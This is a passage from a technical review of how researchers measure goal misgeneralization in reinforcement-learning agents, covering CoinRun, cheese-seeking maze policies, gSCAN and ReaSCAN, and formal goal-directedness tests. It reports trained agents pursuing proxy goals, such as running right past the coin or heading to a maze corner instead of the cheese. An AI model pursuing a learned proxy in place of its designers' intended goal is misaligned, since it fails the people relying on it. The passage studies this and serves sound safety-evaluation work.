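Langosco and colleagues found that placing just 2% of the training coins at random greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that larger shares reduced it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that the 2% prevented it, a slightly stronger claim than Langosco and colleagues make.

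Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on training levels but goal misgeneralization on test levels. This mismatch matters less than it might seem for showing that agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal, because reaching the end of a test level usually takes some skill. But an agent may also die or get stuck on a test level, and the two published rates don't show how often this happened.

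Suppose two agents each play 100 test levels. Agent A collects the coin in 40, reaches the end without it in 55, and dies or gets stuck in 5. Agent B collects the coin in 40, reaches the end without it in 25, and dies or gets stuck in 35. B's rate of goal misgeneralization is less than half of A's, but B collects no more coins and is worse at the game because it dies or gets stuck more often. If both agents had the same low failure rate on the training levels, which is possible, the published measures would make B look like an improvement.

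A fall in goal misgeneralization after training with random coins could be partly a loss of skill, but a replication by Shah and colleagues makes it unlikely that this is the main explanation. They trained agents with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and these agents collected coins placed anywhere. They measured average reward, which comes only from coins, so the improvement could not have come from agents dying or getting stuck more often. The clearest report would give all three outcomes (coin, end of the level, neither) for both the training and the test levels.

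### Coins collected by accident

Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible, much like the object in the 5 × 5 mazes, to measure how often the agent succeeded by accident. This gave them the rate of goal misgeneralization to expect from an agent that completely ignores coins.

Even the agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin had a lower rate than this. The visible coin may have attracted them a little. They may also have died or got stuck more often than the baseline allowed for, which would also reduce how often they reached the end without the coin. The two failure rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

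Shah and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested them over 1,000 episodes, once with visible coins and once with invisible ones. The average rewards were nearly identical, so these agents probably collected almost all of their coins by accident. Testing the same agents in both conditions is a good design because their general skill at the game can't explain any difference in reward.

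A baseline that differs from the agent in skill is much harder to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a crude program that randomly switched between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, collected the coin in 55.50%.

With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is not due to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the agent may have passed more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When they watched it play, it kept moving right without seeking out the coin.

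The choice of baseline also affects their main claim. The paper promotes a proprietary method, whose agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues compare its lead over the crude program (16.20 points) with the standard agent's lead (3.63 points) and call this a more than four-fold improvement. With an equally skilled agent that ignored coins as the baseline, the standard agent's lead might have been close to zero, which would make the ratio meaningless. The increase from the standard agent's 59% to 72% does not depend on the baseline and is easier to interpret.

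### Skills that are hard to lose

Another weakness of CoinRun as a test of skill is that an agent can do fairly well without seeing anything. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced this family of games, reports scores for policies trained with their view of the game masked. Such a policy scores 5 out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun, so it reaches the coin in about half the levels. It scores 4 out of 10 in the harder version of Maze.

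If a change stopped a CoinRun agent from making out the obstacles, it might therefore still finish many levels. A tester who saw it reach the end half the time could wrongly conclude that its skill had survived. It helps to rescale the score so that the blind policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 1:

(score − blind score) / (best score − blind score).

With a blind score of 5, a CoinRun agent that scores 7.5 out of 10 on its training levels gets (7.5 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.5. It has half of the skill that depends on seeing the game, although its original score makes this look closer to three quarters. The blind score has to come from the same kind of level as the agent's score, because moving the coin changes how often a blind policy finds it.

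Testing a harder skill is better still. In the harder version of Jumper, another game in the collection, the blind policy scores only 1 out of 10, so a high score there is much stronger evidence that the agent can still see and respond to its surroundings. A high proxy score can likewise be weak evidence of skill. If the proxy goal is to move right in a level without obstacles, a program that only presses one key will achieve it perfectly.

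### Averages that hide stuck agents

Average scores, like average step counts, can hide stuck agents. To check for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one corner maze, with the same walls and starting position but the cheese on a different square each time. They tested one trained agent from each set-up on all of them. Some agents that reached the cheese in most places did badly when it was on particular squares.

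An agent that always reached the cheese on 110 of the 122 squares and never on the other 12 would average about 90%, as would an agent that succeeded nine times out of ten on every square. The first agent has a specific fault, which someone could investigate by looking at what it does on those 12 squares. If it goes to the corner instead, it is pursuing the proxy goal there, but if it walks into a wall, its skill has failed.

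Recording that an agent "got stuck" doesn't settle this either. Armstrong and colleagues show a CoinRun agent that reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it. In another level, the agent stayed on the left because of the monsters ahead. In both cases the agent stopped making progress without getting the coin, but in the first it had already reached its proxy target, the end of the level. A tester can separate such cases by recording whether the agent reached the proxy target before it stopped.

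A tester who uses too few levels can miss a rare fault, just as one who uses too few training runs can miss a rare kind of agent. A fault that affects 1 level in 100 has an 8% chance of not appearing in any of 256 randomly generated levels. When it does appear, it typically affects two or three of them and lowers the average score by about one percentage point, so the tester is more likely to notice it by checking the lowest-scoring levels than by checking the average.

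## Separating failure to recognise the target from pursuit of another

A high proxy score shows that an agent can still navigate, but not that it could have gone to the intended object instead. To collect that object, the agent has to see it, choose it over the alternatives and reach it, and a new combination of features can make it fail at any of these steps.

Suppose a designer trains an agent to reach yellow lines, then tests it in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. If the new colours disrupt its movement, it may reach neither object, and the three scores will show the loss of skill. But if it can't recognise the red line, it will walk straight to the gem, as it would if it recognised both objects and preferred the gem. These last two cases produce the same scores, so a tester needs other evidence to tell them apart.

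### The line that vanished

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agent in the original maze experiment often could not see the line. The game draws each level at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore consider the original evidence of a preference for the gem relatively weak.

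A short calculation shows how weak. Assume that an agent goes to the only object it can see, and that if it sees neither, it is equally likely to reach either one first. Ignore accidental contact. Let a be the share of levels in which only the gem survives the shrinking, and b the share in which only the line does. The gem survives in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so a − b = 0.3, however the two kinds of disappearance overlap. An agent with no preference then reaches the gem first in

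a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2 = 0.65

of the levels. The table compares it with two other imaginary agents.

| Agent | Reaches the gem first |
|---|---|
| Detects any object in its image, no preference | 65% |
| Detects any object in its image, always prefers the gem | 80–90%, depending on b |
| Never detects a red line | 90% |

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Vanishing lines alone would not produce such a high figure in an agent with no preference. But the figure is about equally consistent with an agent that prefers the gem and one that can't detect red lines at all, so it is poor evidence that the agent chose colour over shape.

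The shrinking probably affected training too. If the yellow line was missing from about half of the training images, the agent often had to find a target it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a routine such as following the left-hand wall. An agent following that routine could reach the gem without having chosen it.

In their redesigned 5 × 5 maze, both shapes stay visible after the shrinking. They also redrew the objects, because the original yellow line and gem were slightly different shades and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Most agents still went to the gem rather than the red line, so the result does not depend on lines vanishing.

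However, the redesign guarantees only that the line is in the image. An agent that finds objects through the green colour channel still can't detect a pure red line on a black background.

### Where the definitions disagree

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that can't see the intended object can be a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues set two conditions: the agent earns a low reward in the test environment, and on average

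p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

which is their formal test of goal-directed behaviour: the agent's path τ must be more likely if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a fixed rule. Neither condition mentions whether the agent could have done the intended task.

Shah and colleagues do require this, and they judge it by whether someone could quickly tune the model to do the task. Tuning could mean a little further training or, for a language model, a better prompt.

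The two definitions give different results on a test set containing only levels where the shrinking has erased the red line and left the gem. Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach lines, and it walks straight to the gem every time. Its paths are clearly goal-directed and it gets no reward, so under Langosco and colleagues' definition this is goal misgeneralization. Their introduction describes an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position and competently goes to the wrong place. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because tuning cannot make the agent head for a line that isn't in its image. At best, it could learn to search the maze.

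The best argument for the broader definition is that a skilled agent heading for the wrong object can do the same damage whether or not it could have seen the right one. The definition is also easier to apply to a finished experiment, because a tester can work from recorded paths and rewards without retraining anything.

The best argument for the narrower definition, which separates failure to recognise the target from pursuit of another, is that it helps the designer fix the agent. If the agent can't see the line, the designer should first give it a sharper image. It may then go to the line without any change to what it learned to pursue. If it still goes to the gem, the designer has to change the training. This makes the narrower definition seem more useful for repair, but a safety assessment shouldn't treat an agent as harmless just because it has trouble seeing the line.

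The narrower definition is hard to apply consistently, even to Shah and colleagues' own examples. They say the agent that followed the anti-expert was capable of moving through the environment and imitating another agent, but neither capability is enough to discover the correct order of the spheres without a reliable guide. The agent clearly fits the broader definition, but to show that it fits the narrower one, someone would have to tune it briefly and see whether it learned to explore.

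Shah and colleagues call the meaning of "quick tuning" a thorny question. In their flight-booking example, they assume that one can change the assistant's three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of picking the most expensive flight, because weights of (1, 0, 0) make it do so. It is not capable of picking the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its three features records that. A neural network has no such short list of features, so a tester has to find out by experiment what the network can detect.

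### Controls for seeing and choosing

Three controls help separate the two explanations: testing the agent with the intended object alone, making both objects equally visible, and retraining the agent briefly. The table applies them to an agent that went to the yellow gem when the designer wanted the red line.

| Control | Result | Most likely meaning | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line alone | Goes straight to it | It can see and reach the line | Whether it still detects the line when a gem is present |
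| Red line alone | Wanders as if the maze were empty | It can't see the line | It may see the line and ignore it |
| Equal visibility | Still goes to the gem | The image did not cause the preference | The network may still detect one object more easily |
| Equal visibility | No longer prefers the gem | Visibility caused the preference | The change may also have affected its skill |
| Brief retraining on red lines | Learns much faster than a new agent | It was capable of the task | It may have needed only its old navigation skill |
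| Brief retraining on red lines | Learns no faster than a new agent | It lacked the capability | Its old habits may have slowed it down |

The easiest control is to test the agent with only the intended object present, and the result is clearest if the agent goes straight to it. If it does this but goes to the gem when both are present, it can probably recognise the intended object but is pursuing the gem instead.

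The number of steps an agent takes to reach an object should be compared with the number the same agent takes when the object is invisible. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's tests with both objects invisible, some agents took an average of only 38 steps to reach one, compared with 96 for random movement. A tester who saw an agent reach a lone red line in 38 steps might conclude that it could see the line dimly, even if it was only searching efficiently.

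If the agent wanders, the tester can run it on the same maze with and without the line, and compare the probabilities it assigns to each move from the same square. If the probabilities change, the agent detects the line, even if it doesn't go to it. It may treat the line as a wall. If the probabilities are the same on every square, the line doesn't influence the agent's behaviour, but some part of the network may still represent it.

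To match visibility, a tester should compare the objects in the image the agent receives, after any shrinking, and in each colour channel separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried a grey background, against which lines of every pure colour show up in all three channels. Agents trained on yellow lines had treated red and green lines differently when choosing between a line and a yellow gem. This difference disappeared on the grey background, as expected if visibility had caused it. But the agents also lost much more of their skill in these tests, so their choices were weaker evidence of preference.

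Brief retraining comes closest to Shah and colleagues' definition. *UAS Visual Navigation in Large and Unseen Environments via a Meta Agent* (2025) compares retraining with training from scratch for a simulated drone, though not as a test of goals. A policy already trained on a range of navigation tasks in a residential area learned to navigate a university campus in about 2,000 episodes, while a new policy needed about 50,000.

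A similar result for the maze agent would be hard to interpret. The original agent can already navigate, while a new one has to learn both to navigate and to find red lines. The original agent might therefore learn quickly even if it had never been able to detect a red line. A fairer comparison would include a third agent, trained in the same mazes to reach something unrelated, such as a blue cross. Suppose a new agent needs 10 million steps to learn to reach red lines, and the original and third agents need 1 million each. The original agent's advantage then probably comes from navigation. If the original agent needs only 50,000 steps while the third still needs 1 million, the original probably already had most of what it takes to recognise the line.

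The tester should also check how the agent behaves around gems after retraining. An agent that goes to red lines when no gems are present but still prefers gems has gained or recovered an ability without changing its preference.

### Agents told which object to find

The maze agents had to infer their target from rewards. In grounded SCAN (gSCAN), a written command names the target, so there is less doubt about what the agent should do. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, placed an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with coloured circles, squares and cylinders, and gave it commands such as "walk to the small red square". The network learned from more than 300,000 demonstrations and had to produce the whole sequence of actions, which counted as correct only if every action matched the reference sequence.

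Nothing can vanish through shrinking here, because the network receives each object's colour, shape and size as ones and zeros. It still has to connect the words to the right object. Two of the tests use unseen combinations of colour and shape:

- In the *yellow squares* test, yellow squares were targets in training, but the commands never called them yellow.
- In the *red squares* test, red squares appeared in training only as background objects and never as targets.

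Ruis and colleagues' network scored 97.7% on ordinary test examples, 55.0% on yellow squares and 23.5% on red squares. The last two scores varied greatly between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 39 and 22 percentage points.

The red squares result may involve more than a failure to combine two words. When the command was "the red square", the network got 8.5% right, whereas choosing one of the six objects at random and walking there correctly would give 16.7%. A network that had learned never to go to red squares would also score below chance, and that rule would never have caused an error in training. Unlike the held-out squares in dSprites, these red squares appeared throughout training, but never as the target, so this split may accidentally supply a proxy. The evidence is only suggestive, because the network also failed a command if it made an error on the way to the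 right object.

Some of the test examples were also too easy. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, found that the agent needed both colour and shape to identify the target in only about 63% of the examples in each of the two tests. In the rest, colour or shape alone was enough, as when the square was the only yellow object. Their own benchmark adds distractors that match the target in all but one respect, such as a yellow circle and a blue square beside a yellow square. It also uses longer commands, such as "the red square that is in the same row as the blue circle", so its lower scores don't come from the distractors alone.

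Later networks did much better. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used a Transformer in which the command and the grid influence each other's processing. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) improved on this design. The table gives the percentage of fully correct action sequences. The last column is for targets south-west of the agent, a direction it never had to walk during training.

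| Benchmark | Network | Yellow squares | Red squares | South-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gSCAN | Original recurrent network, 2020 | 55.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| gSCAN | Transformer, 2021 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| gSCAN | Improved Transformer, 2022 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| ReaSCAN | Recurrent network adapted from gSCAN, 2021 | 50.4 | 14.7 | – |
| ReaSCAN | Graph network, 2021 | 92.3 | 42.1 | – |
| ReaSCAN | Transformer of 2021 | 96.7 | 58.9 | – |
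| ReaSCAN | Improved Transformer, 2022 | 99.6 | 93.1 | – |

Part of the improvement on ReaSCAN came from fixing a fault in the input. ReaSCAN has boxes that can contain other objects. When an object was in the top left corner of a box, the benchmark added the two descriptions together, and the network couldn't separate the object's features from the box's. Sikarwar and colleagues described the box with a separate set of numbers. This change alone raised the 2021 Transformer's score on red squares from 58.9% to 70.7%. As in the shrunken mazes, some of the apparent difficulty with a new combination came from failing to recognise the object.

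### Wrong object or wrong path

An agent can fail a command by picking the wrong object, or by picking the right one and taking the wrong actions. Ruis and colleagues tried to separate these errors using the network's *attention weights*, which show how strongly it draws on each cell of the grid. On ordinary examples, the target's cell had the highest average weight in 94% of episodes. In failed episodes, the figure was 0.08% for yellow squares and 47% for red squares. They concluded that the network was failing to identify the target. Sikarwar and colleagues point out that the 47% fits this conclusion poorly, because the network was attending most to the right object in almost half of its failures with red squares.

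Qiu and colleagues looked at where the agent ended up. In another gSCAN test, which combines "pull" with "while spinning", a pairing that never occurred in training, their agent produced the right sequence 22% of the time but finished in the right place 88% of the time, so it had usually found the object and handled it incorrectly. With targets to the south-west, it ended in the right row or column in about 78% of cases, but never both. Sikarwar and colleagues object that the final position mixes the two kinds of error, and that pushing or pulling an object can leave the agent far from where the target started.

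In a more direct test, they added the number of the target's square to every command, in training and at test, so that the network no longer had to work out which object was meant. On gSCAN, the network then scored 99.9% on yellow squares and 100% on red squares. On ReaSCAN, its score on red squares rose from 93.1% to 99.9%, so almost all the earlier errors there came from failing to find the target. The score stayed at 0% for targets to the south-west and was 23.4% for pulling while spinning. In these cases, the agents had the target's location but could not produce the new sequence of actions.

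The network that received the locations was newly trained, so its success doesn't prove where the original network went wrong on any particular command. Sikarwar and colleagues' second test examined the original network. They froze the part that processes the command and grid, and trained a single linear layer to read the target's location from it. On ReaSCAN's red squares, this layer found the target 85.7% of the time. When the full network failed, the layer also failed 87.9% of the time. So most of these failures arose before the network started to produce actions.

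Later work follows the same division. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, say that Transformers identify new targets well, but that no general approach had worked well for producing new action sequences. Their method generates worked examples for the network to consult, and it substantially improved performance on one previously unsolved test. Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *NeSyCoCo*, focus on identifying the target. Their system turns a command into a small logical program, such as "blue and square", and scores each object against it. They report the best results on ReaSCAN at the time.

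Picking the wrong object in these tests is not enough to show a wrong goal. An agent that goes to a red circle when told to find a red square may be confused about the command. To make a stronger case, a tester would need to show that the agent's errors follow a rule that also worked in training, such as avoiding red squares. ReaSCAN's distractors can help because each one differs from the target in a known way, so a tester can count how often the agent goes to each kind.

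*Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for more realistic searches. It automatically sorts every failed episode into one of four classes: the agent accepted the wrong object, missed the right one, ran out of places to explore or ran out of steps. These classes separate recognition errors from search errors, but a tester looking for goal misgeneralization would have to add a class for an agent that recognised the right object and went to another one anyway.

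## Working out which goal the agent pursued

When an agent keeps its skill and recognises the intended object but still goes somewhere else, the tester has to work out what goal it was pursuing, and its behaviour usually fits several. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level may be heading for the end, for the wall there, or to the right. A high proxy score, like those Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to check for skill, is evidence that the agent pursued the proxy the tester thought of, but the agent might have scored just as well on other proxies.

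Training rules out some candidate goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about which goals agents tend to learn, lists five possible goals for the grid agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. "Collect only apples" and "collect only shields" would both have failed in training. The other three would have worked about equally well: collect both, collect shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields (one per monster) and then apples. Only "collect both" fits the agent's behaviour in the longer test episodes.

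Some ambiguity about an agent's goal is harmless. If coins are the only source of reward, an agent that values each one at 10 points makes the same choices as an agent that values each one at 20, so no experiment can distinguish them. Ambiguity matters when goals lead to the same behaviour in the levels observed so far but different behaviour in others. A tester can often resolve it by building a level where the behaviour would differ, but can't rely on old observations alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides it.

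### Rival goals in CoinRun

The table shows how an agent with each of three possible goals would behave in three kinds of CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues ran the first two tests. The third is hypothetical.

| Goal | Coin moved to the middle | End wall that the agent can pass through | Mirrored level, with the end on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Takes the coin | Goes wherever the coin is | Runs left to the coin |
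| Reach the end wall | Runs on to the wall | Stops at the wall | Runs left to the wall |
| Move right | Runs on to the wall | Goes through the wall | Stays near the start |

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing it, but "reach the wall" and "move right" still predicted the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so its true rate of stopping at the wall is unlikely to be more than about 3%.

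Goals other than "move right" are still possible. An agent whose goal was to reach the furthest point of the level would also have gone through the wall, and telling the two goals apart would take something like the mirrored level. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments, but they needed only one plausible proxy to show goal misgeneralization.

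An odd mistake sometimes helps to narrow down the goal. In one version of the game with keys and chests, collected keys appear in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. This behavior makes sense if the agent went towards anything that looked like a key, but not if its goal was to own keys.

### The part that acts and the part that predicts reward

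The CoinRun network has two outputs. The *actor* gives the probability of each action, and the *critic* estimates future reward. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which actions to reinforce. After training, the agent uses only the actor to choose actions. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so they could easily have learned the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different goals. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the critic gave its highest estimate when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet gone through, so it had learned to value being at the wall. The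 actor kept moving right anyway, because that was what it had learned to do.

A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted all 114 times that the agent would stop at the wall. This mismatch between the critic and the agent's behavior also means that fixing the critic may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned to assign high value to the intended goal.

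The critic only makes predictions, so it is a little loose to say that it has a goal. Its estimates beyond the wall may also be lower because the agent never saw that part of a level in training. The comparison with and without a coin is stronger evidence because it changes only the coin in a familiar kind of scene.

### Calculating whether a path looks goal-directed

Langosco and colleagues' formal test asks whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all. They adapted it from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain a system by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The test turns each explanation into a prediction and checks which one fits the path τ better:

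1. List the possible goals R and give each a prior probability η(R). Calculate how likely an agent pursuing each goal would be to take the path, and add up the results: p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).
2. Do the same for fixed policies d, which assign an action to each situation without reference to any outcome: p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).
3. Compare the two. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path is goal-directed is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

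Take a ten-step path through ten different squares, with four possible actions on each. Suppose an agent heading for the end of this path would take each step with probability 0.9, and that this goal has a prior of 1/100. It contributes

1/100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0035

to the first sum, and other goals can only add to that. A fixed policy picked at random has a 1/4 chance of assigning the right action to each new square, so the second sum is

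(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095.

The odds favor the goal-directed explanation by about 3,700 to 1, a probability of 0.9997. This explanation incurs a single penalty of 1/100 for specifying the goal and then predicts every step fairly well, whereas the fixed policies require a new guess for each new square.

A path that loops supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the agent walks three times around a block of four squares on an open grid, taking 12 steps. A random fixed policy has to match only four actions, because it repeats them after the first lap. Its probability is (1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.0039. For an agent heading to some square outside the loop, half of these moves lead closer and half lead further away. If it makes a wrong move only 10% of the time, the probability of the whole path is at most 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0000005. A target on the loop doesn't explain the path either, because the agent would have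 stopped there on the first lap. The path therefore favours the fixed-policy explanation by about 7,000 to 1. When Orseau and colleagues tested a path that ran in circles for 25 steps, the ratio was more than 200 million to 1.

The same calculation can estimate which goal the agent is pursuing, since each goal's probability given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). A longer path doesn't always help, because if two targets lie beyond the same corridor, every step along it is equally likely under both goals. Suppose that at a fork after the corridor, the agent takes the right action for its goal with probability 0.9, and the three wrong actions split the remaining 0.1 equally. A single step towards one target then favours that goal by 0.9 to 0.033, or 27 to 1. Testers trying to identify an agent's goal should therefore build levels with forks that separate the candidates.

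### What the verdict depends on

Langosco and colleagues checked the test on the scripted 20 × 20 grid paths described earlier. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better fit.

| Scripted behaviour | Goal-directed | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the target's old position after it has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 |
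| Wanders at random unless it meets its old route | 72 | 69 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The test classifies both the path to the old position and the path to the moved target as goal-directed. Only the reward shows that the path to the old position is a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition of goal misgeneralization semi-formal because it requires this reward to be "low" but doesn't specify how low.

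Both explanations fit the wandering path badly, and the fixed policies are rated more probable only because they fit it slightly better. This result doesn't mean that the tester has found a rule the agent follows. When Orseau and colleagues tested 100 random moves, they similarly got a 92% probability for a fixed policy.

The choice of goals and priors can also change the conclusion. In the ten-step example, the fixed-policy explanation would score higher if the prior on the goal were below about 1 in 366,000. That isn't a concern on a grid with at most 400 target squares, but a video game has far more conceivable goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

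The choice of fixed policies matters just as much. The policies in the ten-step example can assign a different action to every square. Those that Orseau and colleagues used depend only on the agent's last move and on what is directly in front of it, so ten steps to the right through an empty corridor count as the same situation ten times. The first step has a probability of 1/4, and each step to the right makes another more likely. The probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which multiply to about 0.0035. The goal-directed explanation also gave 0.0035, so it loses its lead of 3,700 to 1. This test therefore works least well for goals like "move right", which is what the CoinRun agent seemed to learn.

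The tester also has to decide whether to allow for an agent changing goals partway. Orseau and colleagues scripted a path that headed for a magenta balloon, then turned around and went to a green one. Their goal-directed model scored much better than the fixed policies when it allowed changes of goal (30.3 against 64.5 on the scale used in the table, where lower is better), but worse when it didn't (92.1 against 64.5). Langosco and colleagues did not allow such changes in their version.

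### A mouse with more than one goal

An agent may sometimes pursue the intended goal and sometimes a proxy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a region at the top right corner of the maze, which ranged from a single square for the first network to 15 × 15 squares for the last. The network they studied was trained with a 5 × 5 region and has 3.5 million parameters.

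In 5,239 mazes with the cheese placed elsewhere, the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a point called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went towards the corner, though in some it went to neither.

Three distances helped to predict whether it would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
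- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these three quantities was larger. A statistical model based on all three was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

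They also infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, because straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to affect its choice and shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. The evidence for this is weaker. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When they repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, this distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

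### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 values, called channels. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high values at the position of the cheese, including when the cheese was in parts of the maze where it had never been in training.

To find out whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the mouse largely through the position of the cheese, but not entirely, or the first figure would have been close to zero.

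Changing just one of the 32,768 values could also redirect the mouse. Setting one value in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

To measure the effect, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per move was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Over a ten-step path, that increase would about double the chance of going straight to the square, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

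In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference, calculated from a maze with and without an open path to the extreme top right, made it more likely to go to the corner. The two edits also worked when combined. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't keep it away from the corner.

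The cheese edit usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so it may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing its goals. Changing an agent's behaviour by editing its internals doesn't necessarily show whether the edit changed what the agent recognises or what it pursues.

These results make it hard to say that the mouse has one wrong goal. Describing its goal as reaching the corner is false in most of the test mazes, and describing it as reaching the cheese is false in many of the rest. We could say that the mouse has two goals and the layout determines which one it pursues, or that it has a single goal that weighs closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner. The edits slightly favour two goals, because the researchers could weaken one tendency and strengthen the other separately, but a single trade-off could also have parts that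 can be edited separately.

The single-goal description fits some of the other networks better. Those trained with the cheese in a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region did not pursue it outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. A tester who gets mixed results should report how often the agent pursued each target and under what conditions, since one label for the whole agent would hide these details.

### Are these just habits?

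A sceptic could object that these agents don't have goals at all. On this view, a CoinRun agent has learned local habits, such as moving right when the way is clear and jumping when something is in front of it. It reaches the end of the level because those habits lead there.

Orseau and colleagues give an example of a habit that might look like a goal. One of their paths follows the walls of a grid, which could be explained equally well by a goal of avoiding walls or by the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn". Their test strongly favours a fixed policy. They follow Dennett in treating a thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

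The usual reply is that goal misgeneralization is defined only in terms of behaviour, so even a purely reactive system can count as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues point to the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, and a full description of how it does so would be a huge list of numbers. The description "it wants to win" is much shorter and still predicts a lot of what the network does.

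This reply works, but it weakens the claim. If a goal is just a useful summary of behaviour, it should predict what the agent does when its usual habits no longer lead to the same outcome. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, note that psychologists similarly distinguish habits, which are relatively insensitive to the value of their outcomes, from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on that value. In a maze, one could block the agent's usual route and see whether it takes a detour.

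By this standard, there is stronger reason to think the mouse has a goal than the CoinRun agent, since the mouse finds its way through mazes it has never seen, where a memorised sequence of moves would soon fail. The CoinRun agent also copes with new obstacles, but "move right" is a poor test case because a habit of moving right and a goal of moving right would produce almost the same actions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

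MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing. In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is

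0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

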